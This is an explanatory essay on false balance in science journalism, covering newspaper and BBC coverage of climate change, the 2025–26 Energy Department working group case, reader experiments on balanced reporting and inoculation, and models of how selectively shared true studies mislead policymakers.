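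In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) counted people instead of judging articles. They listed 386 prominent contrarians who had spoken at a sceptics' conference, served as lead authors on a sceptical report or been profiled on DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation. They compared how often these contrarians and the 386 most-cited climate scientists appeared in about 100,000 online and print articles.

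Petersen and colleagues found that contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than scientists did (26,072 versus 17,530). In 30 mainstream outlets, the totals were nearly equal, at 2,482 for contrarians and 2,463 for scientists. When the comparison included only the 224 contrarians who had published climate research and the 224 most-cited scientists, the scientists appeared in 38% more mainstream articles than the contrarians.

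These figures are weaker evidence of false balance than they first appear. DeSmog profiles people partly because they are prominent in public debate, whereas a scientist can be highly cited without ever speaking to a reporter. Comparing groups of equal size also exaggerates the contrast, as Petersen and colleagues partly acknowledge. Suppose 970 scientists accept a finding and 30 reject it, and reporters write 100 articles that each quote one person from each side. The average dissenter then appears more than three times and the average supporter only about 0.1 times, although the two sides are quoted equally often.

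Petersen and colleagues also examined the text of 2,256 articles from six large American and British outlets. Only about 7% featured both a famous scientist and a famous sceptic from the study's lists, though the figure was 12% in the *Wall Street Journal*. Some of the other articles may have quoted people who were on neither list.

By 2019, newspapers had largely stopped treating the cause of climate change as an even dispute. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, studied 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand from 2005 to 2019. They drew a random sample of 4,856 articles from about 246,000. Two people coded each article independently and agreed on about 90% of them. Of the 2,662 articles that addressed the causes of climate change, 2,397 (90%) reflected the scientific consensus, 150 (6%) gave human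 and natural causes equal weight, and 113 (4%) denied or played down the human role.

The averages hide large differences between newspapers:

| Newspaper | Reflected the consensus | Gave equal weight | Denied or played down the human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toronto Star* | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| *Guardian* and *Observer* | 95.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| *Washington Post* | 93.7% | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| *New York Times* | 91.2% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
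| *Daily Mail* and *Mail on Sunday* | 72.5% | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| *Daily Telegraph* and *Sunday Telegraph* (Australia) | 71.2% | 15.4% | 13.5% |
| *National Post* (Canada) | 70.8% | 9.2% | 20.0% |

In the *Daily Mail* and the *National Post*, articles that rejected the consensus were about twice as common as articles that balanced it against natural causes. The papers' conservative politics are a more likely reason for this than a norm of balance, which does not explain one-sided articles.

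The results are not perfectly comparable with those from 2004, because McAllister and colleagues included letters and opinion pieces and left out the *Wall Street Journal* and *Los Angeles Times*, but these differences do not easily explain such a large fall. Accuracy was lowest in 2010 (82%), after hackers published emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and highest in 2015 (96%), the year of the Paris climate agreement.

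Researchers kept citing the 2004 study after reporters had moved away from the practice it described. McAllister and colleagues found that other scholars had cited it 808 times since 2016, often as evidence of a continuing problem. There is some evidence that the problem continues. A 2020 study by Rachel Wetts, which McAllister and colleagues cite, found that press releases opposing climate action received about twice as much coverage in three American newspapers as those supporting it.

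### Why reporters gave both sides

Counting articles can show that reporters gave both sides, but not why they did. Balanced coverage was already the norm in 1990, so neither the Information Council on the Environment, which began in 1991, nor the petroleum institute's 1998 plan can have started it. The Marshall Institute's report and the founding of the Global Climate Coalition were early enough to have contributed. The 1998 planners thought they had lost the press, yet Boykoff and Boykoff found that balanced articles were still common in 1997 and 1998.

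Journalists' working habits explain part of the pattern. Few reporters have the time or training to check a scientific claim, and quoting someone who disagrees is a quick substitute. Politics also mattered. In 1989 and 1990, government officials replaced scientists as the sources newspapers quoted most often on global warming. When a president's advisers say the science is uncertain, a reporter has to cover it, regardless of the IPCC's position.

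Even if these explanations are right, a campaign could have succeeded by supplying the opposing views that reporters were already looking for. According to Boykoff and Boykoff, officials often drew on sceptics' findings too. Boykoff and Boykoff did not claim to have isolated a single cause, and recommended interviewing journalists. Records of which reporters a campaign had briefed, and what those reporters wrote before and afterwards, would be even more useful than interviews.

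A study by Maxwell Boykoff, summarised by McAllister and colleagues, found that American newspapers still diverged from the scientific consensus on climate change in 2003 and 2004, while British ones did not. Reporters in both countries like to quote opposing views, so this habit alone cannot account for the difference. American reporters also faced a stronger doubt campaign and a government that was more sceptical about climate policy, but the comparison cannot separate their effects.

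The industry's message has since changed as well. *The Silencing Power of Big Oil's Climate Lies* (Hertsgaard, 2026) describes a review by the campaign group Clean Creatives of 1,859 public messages from four large oil companies between 2020 and 2024. The companies first promised to reach net zero emissions, then argued that energy security required more fossil fuel, and then that people could not do without it. Some of these claims may be misleading, but they concern policy, where an editor has better reason to seek an opposing view.

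### The BBC's rule

British broadcasters have a duty of "due impartiality" on controversial subjects. "Due" means appropriate to the subject, so the rule has never required equal time for every opinion. But BBC producers, out of caution, often invited a sceptic when they invited a climate scientist.

In 2010 the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the BBC, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to review the BBC's science coverage. In his 2011 report he praised most of it, but said that some programme-makers applied the impartiality rule too rigidly and gave marginal opinions too much attention. He imagined an item in which a mathematician finds that two and two make four, a campaigner insists that they make five, and the presenter concludes that the debate goes on.

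The Trust accepted the criticism, but the problem continued. In February 2014 the radio programme *Today* had Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor and prominent critic of climate policy, debate the climate scientist Brian Hoskins. The BBC's complaints unit later found that the programme had not made clear enough that Lawson held a minority view. In August 2017 Lawson falsely claimed on *Today* that official figures showed a slight fall in the world's average temperature over the previous ten years, and the presenter did not correct him. The BBC first defended the interview, then admitted its mistake. In 2018 the regulator Ofcom ruled that the programme had broken accuracy rules.

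In new guidance to staff in September 2018, Fran Unsworth, the BBC's director of news, acknowledged that the BBC got climate change wrong too often. She told journalists that impartiality did not require them to include someone who denied climate change, just as it did not require them to invite a guest to deny a football score. They could still include sceptics in discussions of how fast the climate would change or what governments should do about it.

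The BBC had made a judgment like the one the FCC made about smoking in 1971. It treated the main finding as settled and left details and remedies open to dispute. Under this approach, a guest invited to discuss energy bills can still make a false claim about temperatures, as Lawson did, so the presenter has to know enough to challenge it.

### The Energy Department's working group

In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, convened a Climate Working Group to "provide clarity and balance" on climate science, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. He chose all five members, who were known critics of mainstream climate assessments: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. That spring the administration dismissed about 400 scientists who were working on the next official assessment of the US climate.

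The department published the group's report on 29 July. On the same day, the EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding", as Energy Central's *DOE's climate warming FACA fiasco* notes. The finding, that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, is the legal basis for federal limits on emissions.

The five authors accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet. Their main conclusion is that the effects on the American climate are probably less severe than many scientists believe, according to S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025). They argue that official assessments neglect evidence for this. In their view, many climate models predict too much warming, most kinds of extreme weather in the United States have not increased over the long term, and extra carbon dioxide helps crops grow. They add that cutting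 American emissions would have little effect on global temperatures.

Mainstream research supports some of this. Carbon dioxide does stimulate plant growth, and several recent models do project too much warming. But the IPCC had already allowed for those models in its 2021 projections, so they do not show that its estimates are too high. In September 2025 more than 85 climate scientists published a response of over 400 pages, arguing that the report used evidence selectively and misrepresented other people's research. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded the same month that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute.

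The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires panels that advise the government to meet in public and have a balanced membership. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had opposed Jastrow over missile defence, sued in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reports that they argued the Climate Working Group met in secret and was not "fairly balanced".

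The Energy Department replied that the law exempted the group because it had only exchanged facts with an official, and that the case no longer mattered because Wright had disbanded the group. In September Judge William Young ruled that the exemption did not apply, but he declined to issue an emergency order against the group because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm and they could challenge any later rule that relied on the report, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*.

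In December the government stopped contesting the claim that it had broken the transparency law (Clark, 2025, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). The records Young ordered it to release indicated at least 18 secret meetings (TribLive, *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*). On 30 January 2026 Young declared that the group had been subject to the law. He noted that the department did not deny failing to hold open meetings or assemble a balance of viewpoints, according to a news report republished by the International District Energy Association (2026).

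The plaintiffs' victory had little practical effect on the report. According to the Climate Litigation Database, Young found that releasing the records had remedied the harm from secrecy, and he dismissed the EPA from the case. He did not rule on whether the report's science was sound or order the department to withdraw it.

Both sides in the lawsuit had appealed to balance. Wright wanted a sceptical panel to balance the existing assessments, while the act requires a range of views within each panel. Neither kind of balance has to reflect the evidence. Even if Wright had appointed three sceptics and three mainstream scientists and held every meeting in public, the panel's make-up would still have suggested that experts were evenly split.

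The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026. By then it was relying mainly on the legal argument that Congress had never given it the power to regulate vehicle emissions for their effect on the global climate. Health and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit.

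## Experiments on how balanced reports affect readers

Counting balanced newspaper articles doesn't show how they affect readers, so researchers have randomly assigned people to read different versions of a report and then asked them what they believed. Random assignment matters because people usually choose their own newspapers, and someone who doubts climate science may choose one that publishes similar doubts. In most of these experiments, reading both sides of a settled question made people think experts were more divided. The effects were often small, and there is mixed evidence on whether they extend to opinions about policy.

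### Vaccines, autism and small amounts of dissent

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, gave 327 people one of four news articles. One presented claims both for and against a discredited link between vaccines and autism. The others presented only the claims against the link, only the claims for it, or unrelated information. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines did not cause autism and more likely to believe that medical experts were divided. Their statistical analysis suggested that this belief accounted for the lower certainty.

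*The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) describes a companion experiment with 320 undergraduates, in which readers of a balanced article were also less likely to say they would have their future children vaccinated. This result is worrying, although students' plans are a weak guide to what they will do as parents.

Unlike the one-sided articles, the balanced ones contained arguments for a link, and those arguments could have shaken readers' confidence regardless of the format. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) reviews two other experiments, which had mixed results. In 2004 Corbett and Durfee found that mentioning studies with opposite results changed how certain the science seemed, but adding a comment from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect. In 2012 Jensen and Hurley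 gave people pairs of articles that agreed or disagreed. Disagreement made readers less certain about one issue and more certain about another.

A campaign may not need to make scientists look evenly divided to weaken support for a policy. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) ran a survey experiment with different levels of scientific certainty and found that even modest dissent lowered support for environmental policy. The oil industry planners' 1998 survey had suggested the same. People who become more cautious after hearing of dissent are not necessarily making a mistake. But the finding is awkward for editors, because accurately reporting that a small minority dissents can also reduce support for a policy.

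### Koehler's vote counts

A reader with no other information can reasonably take a two-sided report as a sign of dispute. Koehler controlled for this by giving every participant a table showing exactly how the experts had voted. Some participants saw only the table, and others also saw two opposing comments and an explanation of how he had selected them. Both groups had the same information about the consensus, so any difference between them came from the comments.

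In one experiment, 393 Americans recruited online each considered one of four statements that a panel of leading economists had voted on.

| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
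| A higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Participants rated how far the panel agreed. They also estimated the probability that two randomly chosen panel members would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 further economists would accept the statement. The table alone is enough to answer the question about two panel members. For the carbon tax, the answer is roughly:

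P(same opinion) = 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² ≈ 0.87

For the minimum wage it is about 0.35. Reading a comment from each side cannot change either number.

The comments nevertheless made readers worse at telling the near-unanimous questions from the divided ones. They had little effect on how readers judged the divided questions, but they lowered perceived agreement on the carbon tax and taxi fares, where 4% of the panel or less held the dissenting view. The effect accounted for about 3% of the variation in a combined score for the three measures. It was statistically significant for the rating of agreement and the question about two panel members, but not for the prediction about 20 more economists.

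Readers of the comments were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on these two questions to guide government policy. The comments may have given them a legitimate reason. The dissenter on the carbon tax argued that no tax large enough to solve the problem was feasible, and a reader could hesitate over the policy because of this argument while still believing the vote count. The question about two panel members is a better test because it has a right answer.

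The order of the comments mattered too, and an editor has to choose an order even when both experts get the same number of words. Readers who saw the supporting expert first averaged 3.25 on the five-point policy question, against 2.87 for those who saw the dissenter first.

Koehler had already run three versions of the experiment with film reviews, removing the titles so that participants could not rely on their own opinions. Participants saw how many critics had liked, disliked or been lukewarm about each of ten films, and estimated its overall score on a review website. Critics had mostly praised five of the films and were divided or lukewarm about the others. Some participants also read excerpts from each film's most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such.

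In all three versions, people who read the opposing excerpts distinguished less sharply between the praised and mediocre films. The difference was 0.29 standard deviations in the first version, 0.35 in the second and 0.59 in the third (researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium). In the third version, Koehler had participants rate each excerpt before they judged the film. Readers with excerpts then gave the praised films an average of 84.0 out of 100, against 88.9 for readers with only the vote count. Koehler suspects the effect could be stronger outside the laboratory, because people reading the news probably notice a quotation more than a background figure.

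He excluded participants whose ratings barely distinguished the two groups of films, which removed some people who had the confusion he was testing for. If the opposing excerpts caused that confusion, the exclusions made the effect look smaller than it was.

Koehler offers several possible explanations. Readers may not make enough allowance for how a comment was selected. In a 1980 experiment, people who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard generalised from him to other guards, even though they knew the researchers had picked him because he was unusual. Two opposing comments may also encourage readers to imagine two camps and lean towards assuming an even split, or the conflict itself may make readers unsure. Koehler did not design the experiments to tell these explanations apart, and did not test scientific topics or questions on which people have strong political loyalties.

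### Stating where most experts stand

Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested a politically charged topic, climate change. Their 714 participants roughly matched the US population in age, sex and income. One group read nothing. The other four read a mock news article in which mainstream climate scientists presented their research and contrarian scientists then rejected it and proposed other explanations. Before the article, one of these four groups read a text describing the 97% agreement among climate scientists, another read a warning about false balance, and a third read both.

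| What participants read | Estimated agreement among scientists | Score for support of climate policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% | 3.55 |
| Balanced article | 63.5% | 3.50 |
| Consensus text, then article | 86.1% | 3.70 |
| Warning, then article | 70.0% | 3.53 |
| Consensus text and warning, then article | 83.9% | 3.61 |

The balanced article alone lowered the estimate by 5.4 points, or about 0.24 standard deviations, and the drop was larger among strong supporters of free markets. This only just reached statistical significance. The article had no significant effect on whether people accepted human-caused warming, how much they trusted scientists or which policies they supported.

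People who read about the consensus before the article gave estimates 22.6 points higher than those who read only the article, a difference about four times as large as the drop the article had caused. Part of this may be memory, since participants read the figure of 97% and were then asked to estimate the same figure.

*Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, an experiment on medicinal cannabis, gives some reason to suspect that people may repeat a number without seeing what follows from it. Among participants who answered questions only after reading, a message about 97% agreement among scientists raised estimates of that agreement by about 12 points, but it did not significantly increase belief that a consensus existed.

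A weight-of-evidence statement also prevents a drop in perceived consensus when it comes after the opposing views. Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When Fairness is Flawed*, ran three experiments on climate change. Contrarian views lowered perceived consensus even when a mainstream view accompanied them, regardless of the contrarian's expertise. Readers who then saw a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the scientific position. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), Imundo and Rapp thought that journalists could use such statements to report the consensus accurately while still including fringe voices.

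Reporters can state the scientific consensus in the article itself. In *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) assigned 1,048 people to read control material, a simple statement of the consensus, or an article about climate change with or without a consensus message. People who saw the consensus message perceived more agreement among scientists, including those who read it in the article.

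Koehler's readers also knew where the experts stood, yet the opposing comments still influenced them. This result is compatible with that of Cook and colleagues because the two experiments made different comparisons. Koehler compared people who saw the votes and the comments with people who saw only the votes. Cook and colleagues had no group that read the consensus text without the balanced article, and such a group might have given an estimate even higher than 86.1%. A clear statement of the experts' position can therefore leave readers better informed than before, even if an opposing quotation takes away part of the gain. This fits *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016), an experiment in which weight-of-evidence reporting removed only some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims can create.

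The wording and presentation of a correction probably affect how well it works. Koehler cites an experiment in which false balance still had some effect even when the article said that one expert was among the few who disagreed. In another experiment, figures for the weight of evidence did more to protect people's beliefs about vaccines and autism when they appeared with a photograph of scientists from the majority. To offset a vivid quotation, editors may have to make the correction vivid too.

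Studies disagree more sharply about what happens when the opposing side attacks the consensus directly. Van der Linden and colleagues (2017) followed a consensus message with text from the Oregon Petition, in which more than 31,000 people with science degrees rejected the idea that greenhouse gases were disrupting the climate. The petition text cancelled the benefit of the consensus message. Cook and colleagues suggest that the article they showed readers did less damage because it only implied that scientists disagreed. If they are right, weight-of-evidence reporting will protect readers better from an ordinary two-sided article than from a campaign that disputes how many experts agree.

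Changing readers' estimates of scientific agreement does not necessarily change their political opinions. In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, the consensus text raised those estimates substantially, but the increase in policy support, from 3.50 to 3.70, was not statistically significant. This result is hard to reconcile with Aklin and Urpelainen's finding about modest dissent, and with a 2016 experiment by McCright and others, who found that false balance lowered both acceptance of climate change and support for cutting emissions. McCright's team found the effect among conservatives but not liberals, so differences in the samples' political makeup may explain part of the disagreement.

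### Warning readers beforehand

Psychologists use the term inoculation for warning people about a misleading technique, and explaining how it works, before they encounter it. Cook and colleagues used the tobacco industry's campaign as the example in their warning. Readers who saw it before the balanced article estimated scientific agreement at 70.0%, slightly above the 68.9% estimated by the group that read nothing. The warning thus removed the measured harm, but the consensus text brought estimates much closer to the real figure. Adding the warning to the consensus text brought no further benefit.

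In a second experiment, with 392 participants, Cook and colleagues used the Oregon Petition text. Their warning explained how campaigns use "fake experts", with a cigarette advertisement citing 20,679 physicians as the example. Participants' estimates of scientific agreement averaged 54.5% among those who read nothing, 44.5% among those who read the petition text, and 51.6% among those who read the warning before the petition. These differences in the averages could have arisen by chance. But among strong free-market supporters, the petition text lowered acceptance of climate science, and the warning prevented this.

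Warnings had less effect in a televised format. For *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch ran three laboratory experiments with 887 students at German universities. The students read about an invented disease and a vaccine recommended against it, then watched a mock television discussion in which vaccine deniers questioned the vaccine's safety and the honesty of the health authorities. They reported their attitudes and intentions regarding vaccination before and after the discussion.

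In the second and third experiments, some students first read an explanation of false balance, which left them to decide whether the discussion they were about to watch was an example. Watching the discussion made students less willing to get vaccinated, but the explanation reduced this effect in both experiments. It also protected their confidence in the vaccine, but it protected their general attitude towards the vaccine only in the second experiment.

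The warning's significant effects accounted for about 2% to 4% of the variation in how much students' answers changed. A scientist's rebuttal of the denier's claims accounted for more, about 6% to 15% in the same two experiments. The warning worked equally well with or without a rebuttal, so a broadcaster could use both. Some students may have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly, though Schmid and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain the result.

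Warning readers about false balance can reduce their trust in people as well as in the technique. Readers who saw the warning trusted contrarian scientists less than other readers of the article did. This is useful if the contrarians are part of a doubt campaign, but the same warning could make readers dismiss an honest dissenter.

Researchers disagree about how long the protection lasts. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a review, cites an experiment in which inoculation still fully protected people against climate misinformation a week later. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* also describes inoculation's effects as relatively stable, but notes recent evidence that the effects of simpler warnings and labels may fade. A broadcaster that relied on a short warning might therefore have to keep repeating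 it.

### Changing the guest list or leaving the minority out

Schmid and colleagues tested whether it helps to invite more scientists than deniers, which producers could do instead of staging one-against-one debates. They compared panels of three scientists and three deniers with panels of five scientists and one denier, and found no reliable difference. In their first experiment, with 101 students, the larger group of scientists seemed to help slightly if one of them answered the denier, but this did not recur in the two larger experiments. The extra scientists did not help even in the third experiment, where everyone on the panel spoke.

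More than 80% of the students remembered the exact number of scientists, so most had noticed who was taking part. Perhaps five to one did not seem like an overwhelming majority, or the denier's arguments did harm however many people opposed them. Koehler had suggested that showing expert comments in proportion to their real frequency might correct readers' impressions. The German experiments do not rule this out, because they measured attitudes to vaccination, not perceived consensus, but they are a reason not to rely on outnumbering the denier.

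An editor can also leave the minority view out. This removes all the harm that Koehler measured, because his comparison group never saw the opposing comments. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found that a single repetition made climate-sceptical claims seem truer even to people who accepted the science, so any mention may do some harm. A report that repeats a claim to put it in context may also make it more familiar.

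Outside a laboratory, though, readers will probably hear the claim elsewhere, and those who have never seen it discussed will have no vote count or warning to set against it. Omission also depends entirely on the editor's judgment about which views have enough support to include. In 1965 an editor who left out minority views on leaded petrol would have left out Clair Patterson. With weight-of-evidence reporting, readers would at least have known that he disagreed.

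### One reading in a laboratory and years of campaigning

Most of these experiments measured the effect of a single article, table or discussion, usually within minutes. A small effect might build up over years of similar coverage, or it might disappear by the next day. In Cook and colleagues' first experiment, the people who read nothing already put scientific agreement 28 points below 97%. Some may simply have guessed low, but years of balanced reporting may also have contributed to that gap. If so, an experiment that adds one more article will not measure most of the damage.

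The samples are another weakness. Koehler paid his participants 25 cents for a task of about five minutes, and Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that less educated audiences might respond differently from students. Cook and colleagues' first survey company removed 341 of 1,092 people for failing attention checks, so the results describe unusually careful readers. Participants who read the article had to pass one more check than those who read nothing, which may have made the groups slightly different. *The gateway (mis)belief model* describes a more recent American experiment comparing a consensus message with false balance. Its 207 participants were 45% Democrats and only 13% Republicans, a poor sample for studying the conservatives whom climate campaigns most often try to persuade.

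Researchers have also seldom tested the campaigns' own messages. The George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication reviewed 64 peer-reviewed studies from 1988 to 2025 on how fossil fuel companies communicate about climate change and how the public responds. Only eight tested public responses, mostly consumer attitudes and views of brands. The Oregon Petition text is a rare example of real campaign material in the false-balance experiments. The historical documents show much of what companies hoped to achieve, and the experiments show that similar methods can influence people, but neither measures how many people a particular campaign persuaded.

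Dixon and Clarke, Koehler, Cook and colleagues, Schmid and colleagues, and Imundo and Rapp used news reports, expert comments or staged discussions. None tested a balanced answer from an AI assistant, so their results may not transfer directly to that setting. Someone who gets a two-sided answer from an assistant can ask which side most experts take, but they won't think to ask unless they already suspect that the balance is misleading.

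## Telling manufactured doubt from honest dissent

A computer model can show what years of selected evidence do to someone's beliefs, which an experiment on a single article cannot. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built one to find out whether the tobacco industry's methods could have worked without help from the popularity of smoking or the industry's political donations. In one version, policymakers can become almost certain of something false even though nobody lies and every study is sound.

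### How accurate studies can mislead

The scientists in the model compare two options, such as an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. The new one is in fact better. In each round, the scientists who favour it try it on a fixed number of patients and share their results. The policymakers do no research. They start out sceptical of the new treatment, hear from some of the scientists, and update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. A propagandist sees every result and passes on only those that make the new treatment look worse than the old one. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing.

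Suppose that 20 scientists each try the new treatment on ten patients, and that it works 55% of the time. A typical set of results would be:

| Patients cured in the study | Studies | Total cured | Total not cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than five | 10 | 68 | 32 |
| Exactly five | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Fewer than five | 5 | 17 | 33 |
| All studies | 20 | 110 | 90 |

The full record gives the correct cure rate of 55%. The propagandist forwards only the five studies with fewer than five cures, which give a rate of 34%.

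Now take a policymaker who knows that the true rate is either 55% or 45%, and who starts by giving the higher figure a 25% chance. Each cure multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.55/0.45, or 11/9, and each failure divides them by the same amount:

new odds = old odds × (11/9)^(cures − failures)

If someone hears only from ten typical scientists, she learns of 55 cures and 45 failures, and her confidence in the new treatment rises from 25% to 71%. If a propagandist also sends her five studies with poor results, the totals become 72 cures and 78 failures, and her confidence falls to 9%.

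She has counted some studies twice, because she had probably heard about half of the poor results from the scientists themselves. Weatherall and colleagues allowed this on the grounds that repetition also gives evidence extra influence in real life. If she noticed the repeats, she would end at about 33%, still far below 71%. When they reran the model without double counting, the propagandist was weaker but the overall pattern was similar.

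Over many rounds, the scientists pull the policymaker towards the truth and the propagandist pulls her away. In this example, with double counting, she has to hear from more than 16 of the 20 scientists for their pull to be stronger. When the propagandist's pull is stronger, a longer scientific debate makes her beliefs less accurate. Weatherall and colleagues also found that adding scientists often failed to help policymakers who still listened to the same number of them, because the extra scientists gave the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

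### Why small studies help a propagandist

A study of the new treatment is misleading if fewer than half of its patients recover. With *n* patients, the chance of this is:

P(misleading) = the sum, over every *i* below *n*/2, of C(*n*, *i*) × 0.55^*i* × 0.45^(*n* − *i*)

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* patients out of *n*. The table shows what happens when scientists divide 1,000 patients into studies of different sizes.

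| Patients per study | Studies | Chance that each one misleads | Misleading studies expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 45% | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | 26% | 26 |
| 100 | 10 | 13% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.07% | 0.0007 |

A company that pays for its own research and publishes only the results that suit it would do best with the smallest studies. Suppose it wants to cast doubt on a treatment that cures about 55% of patients. If it ran 1,000 studies of one patient each, it could publish the 450 or so failures and leave out the cures. A single study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly show more cures than failures, so the company would have nothing it wanted to publish.

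If independent scientists already run many small studies, the company may not need to run its own. Passing on those results costs less, and nobody can dismiss the research as industry-funded. Weatherall and colleagues therefore want funders to pay for a few large studies, or scientists to combine their small ones before publishing. They also want universities to stop judging scientists by how many papers they publish.

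A campaign can also use sound research on a different question. According to Weatherall and colleagues, the tobacco industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. His findings were correct, and they helped the industry draw attention to causes other than smoking.

### What a fact-checker would miss

A fact-checker who examined the propagandist's five studies would pass all of them. To expose the campaign, she would need to know how many other studies existed and how the propagandist had chosen these five. If the policymaker knew that there were 20 studies and that she had received every unfavourable one, she could even conclude that the evidence favoured the treatment, because a treatment that worked only 45% of the time would have produced about ten unfavourable studies. The same problem arises when an AI system answers from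 true documents that all come from one side.

The model's policymakers never make this inference, because they take each result at face value. Real officials can discount what a lobbyist sends them, although Weatherall and O'Connor have found in other models that some sensible-looking rules for doing so lead to lasting polarisation. The model's results also depend on noisy evidence. If the new treatment worked 70% of the time, only about 5% of the ten-patient studies would mislead, and the propagandist would have little to share. The model also assumes that the propagandist cannot influence the scientists. Weatherall and colleagues left out the runs in which the scientists settled on the wrong answer. They show that selective sharing alone can mislead people, but they rely on the historical record for evidence that it delayed action on smoking.

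### Reporters who try to be fair

Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a well-meaning journalist as the policymakers' only source. In each round, the journalist reported one randomly chosen result in favour of each treatment, reusing an old result if a side had no new one. Policymakers never did better with this journalist than with one who reported two random results or every result, and they often learned much more slowly.

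They still moved towards the truth, because the studies that favour the better treatment tend to be more decisive. In the example above, the favourable studies average 6.8 cures and the unfavourable ones 3.4. A balanced pair therefore averages 10.2 cures among 20 patients, compared with 11 for two studies picked at random, so it still favours the better treatment, but only weakly.

Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023), in *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, modelled news about events that vary in size, such as hurricane seasons. Their fair reporter matches every event above what the public considers normal with one below it. Suppose the average season has become one standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) worse than the public's idea of normal. If severity follows a bell curve, about 84% of seasons are now worse than that, but the reporter presents equal numbers of worse and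 milder ones. Readers would conclude that the average season is only about 0.38 standard deviations worse than normal.

What the public considers normal determines what reporters present as balanced. If the public is mistaken, balanced coverage helps keep it mistaken, and a campaign that shifts people's idea of the middle position also shifts the coverage.

Fairness often improved readers' beliefs when reporters also exaggerated or covered only extreme events, because it pulled a distorted picture back towards the middle. Mohseni and colleagues also expect it to help where partisan outlets report only one side. But when they made readers likely to ignore reports far from what they already believed (confirmation bias), fair reporting usually made beliefs less accurate. It supplied two clusters of reports, and readers tended to settle near the closer one, which could polarise the public.

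These readers are simpler than real ones. They assume that events follow a bell curve, never notice when the reports don't fit it, and learn only the size of the event from each story. A real article can also say that mild seasons have become rare. Mohseni and colleagues recommend adding this kind of context, and they treat their findings as hypotheses for experiments to test.

### Proposed tests for harmful dissent

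If every claim in a campaign can be true, an editor cannot recognise it by fact-checking alone. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, think that asking about motives, the most obvious alternative, works badly. They discuss the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the IPCC's fourth report. The offer looks like an attempt to buy a conclusion, but honest scientists also set out to obtain particular results, a desire for money or fame can lead to good research, and outsiders can seldom prove that a sceptic is insincere.

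Biddle and Leuschner call dissent detrimental if it holds back knowledge, for example by forcing scientists to answer the same bad objections repeatedly or making them afraid to state their conclusions. They argue that, given industry's current influence on research, dissent is likely to do this when all four of these conditions hold:

- Wrongly rejecting the accepted finding would probably have severe consequences outside science.
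- The dissenting research breaks the established standards of its field.
- The research reduces the risk of error for producers by increasing it for the public.
- Those two risks fall largely on different people.

Their example of biased research concerns bisphenol A, a chemical that may harm health because it resembles the hormone oestrogen. 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found a link to harm, while no industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry's researchers had used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, although toxicologists are supposed to choose animals that respond to the kind of chemical they are testing. This reduced the risk of a false alarm, which would have cost the manufacturers money, but increased the risk of missing a real danger to the public.

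The four conditions fit the tobacco industry's later campaign well. They would also rightly have excluded Clair Patterson's dissent on leaded petrol, which asked producers to bear more risk and the public less. But they would have missed Robert Kehoe, who defended the majority view, and they do not fit creationists, who had no product to protect. Biddle and Leuschner never said that all harmful dissent would meet their conditions, so these gaps don't refute them, but an editor could not rely on the conditions to catch every campaign.

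### The case against such tests

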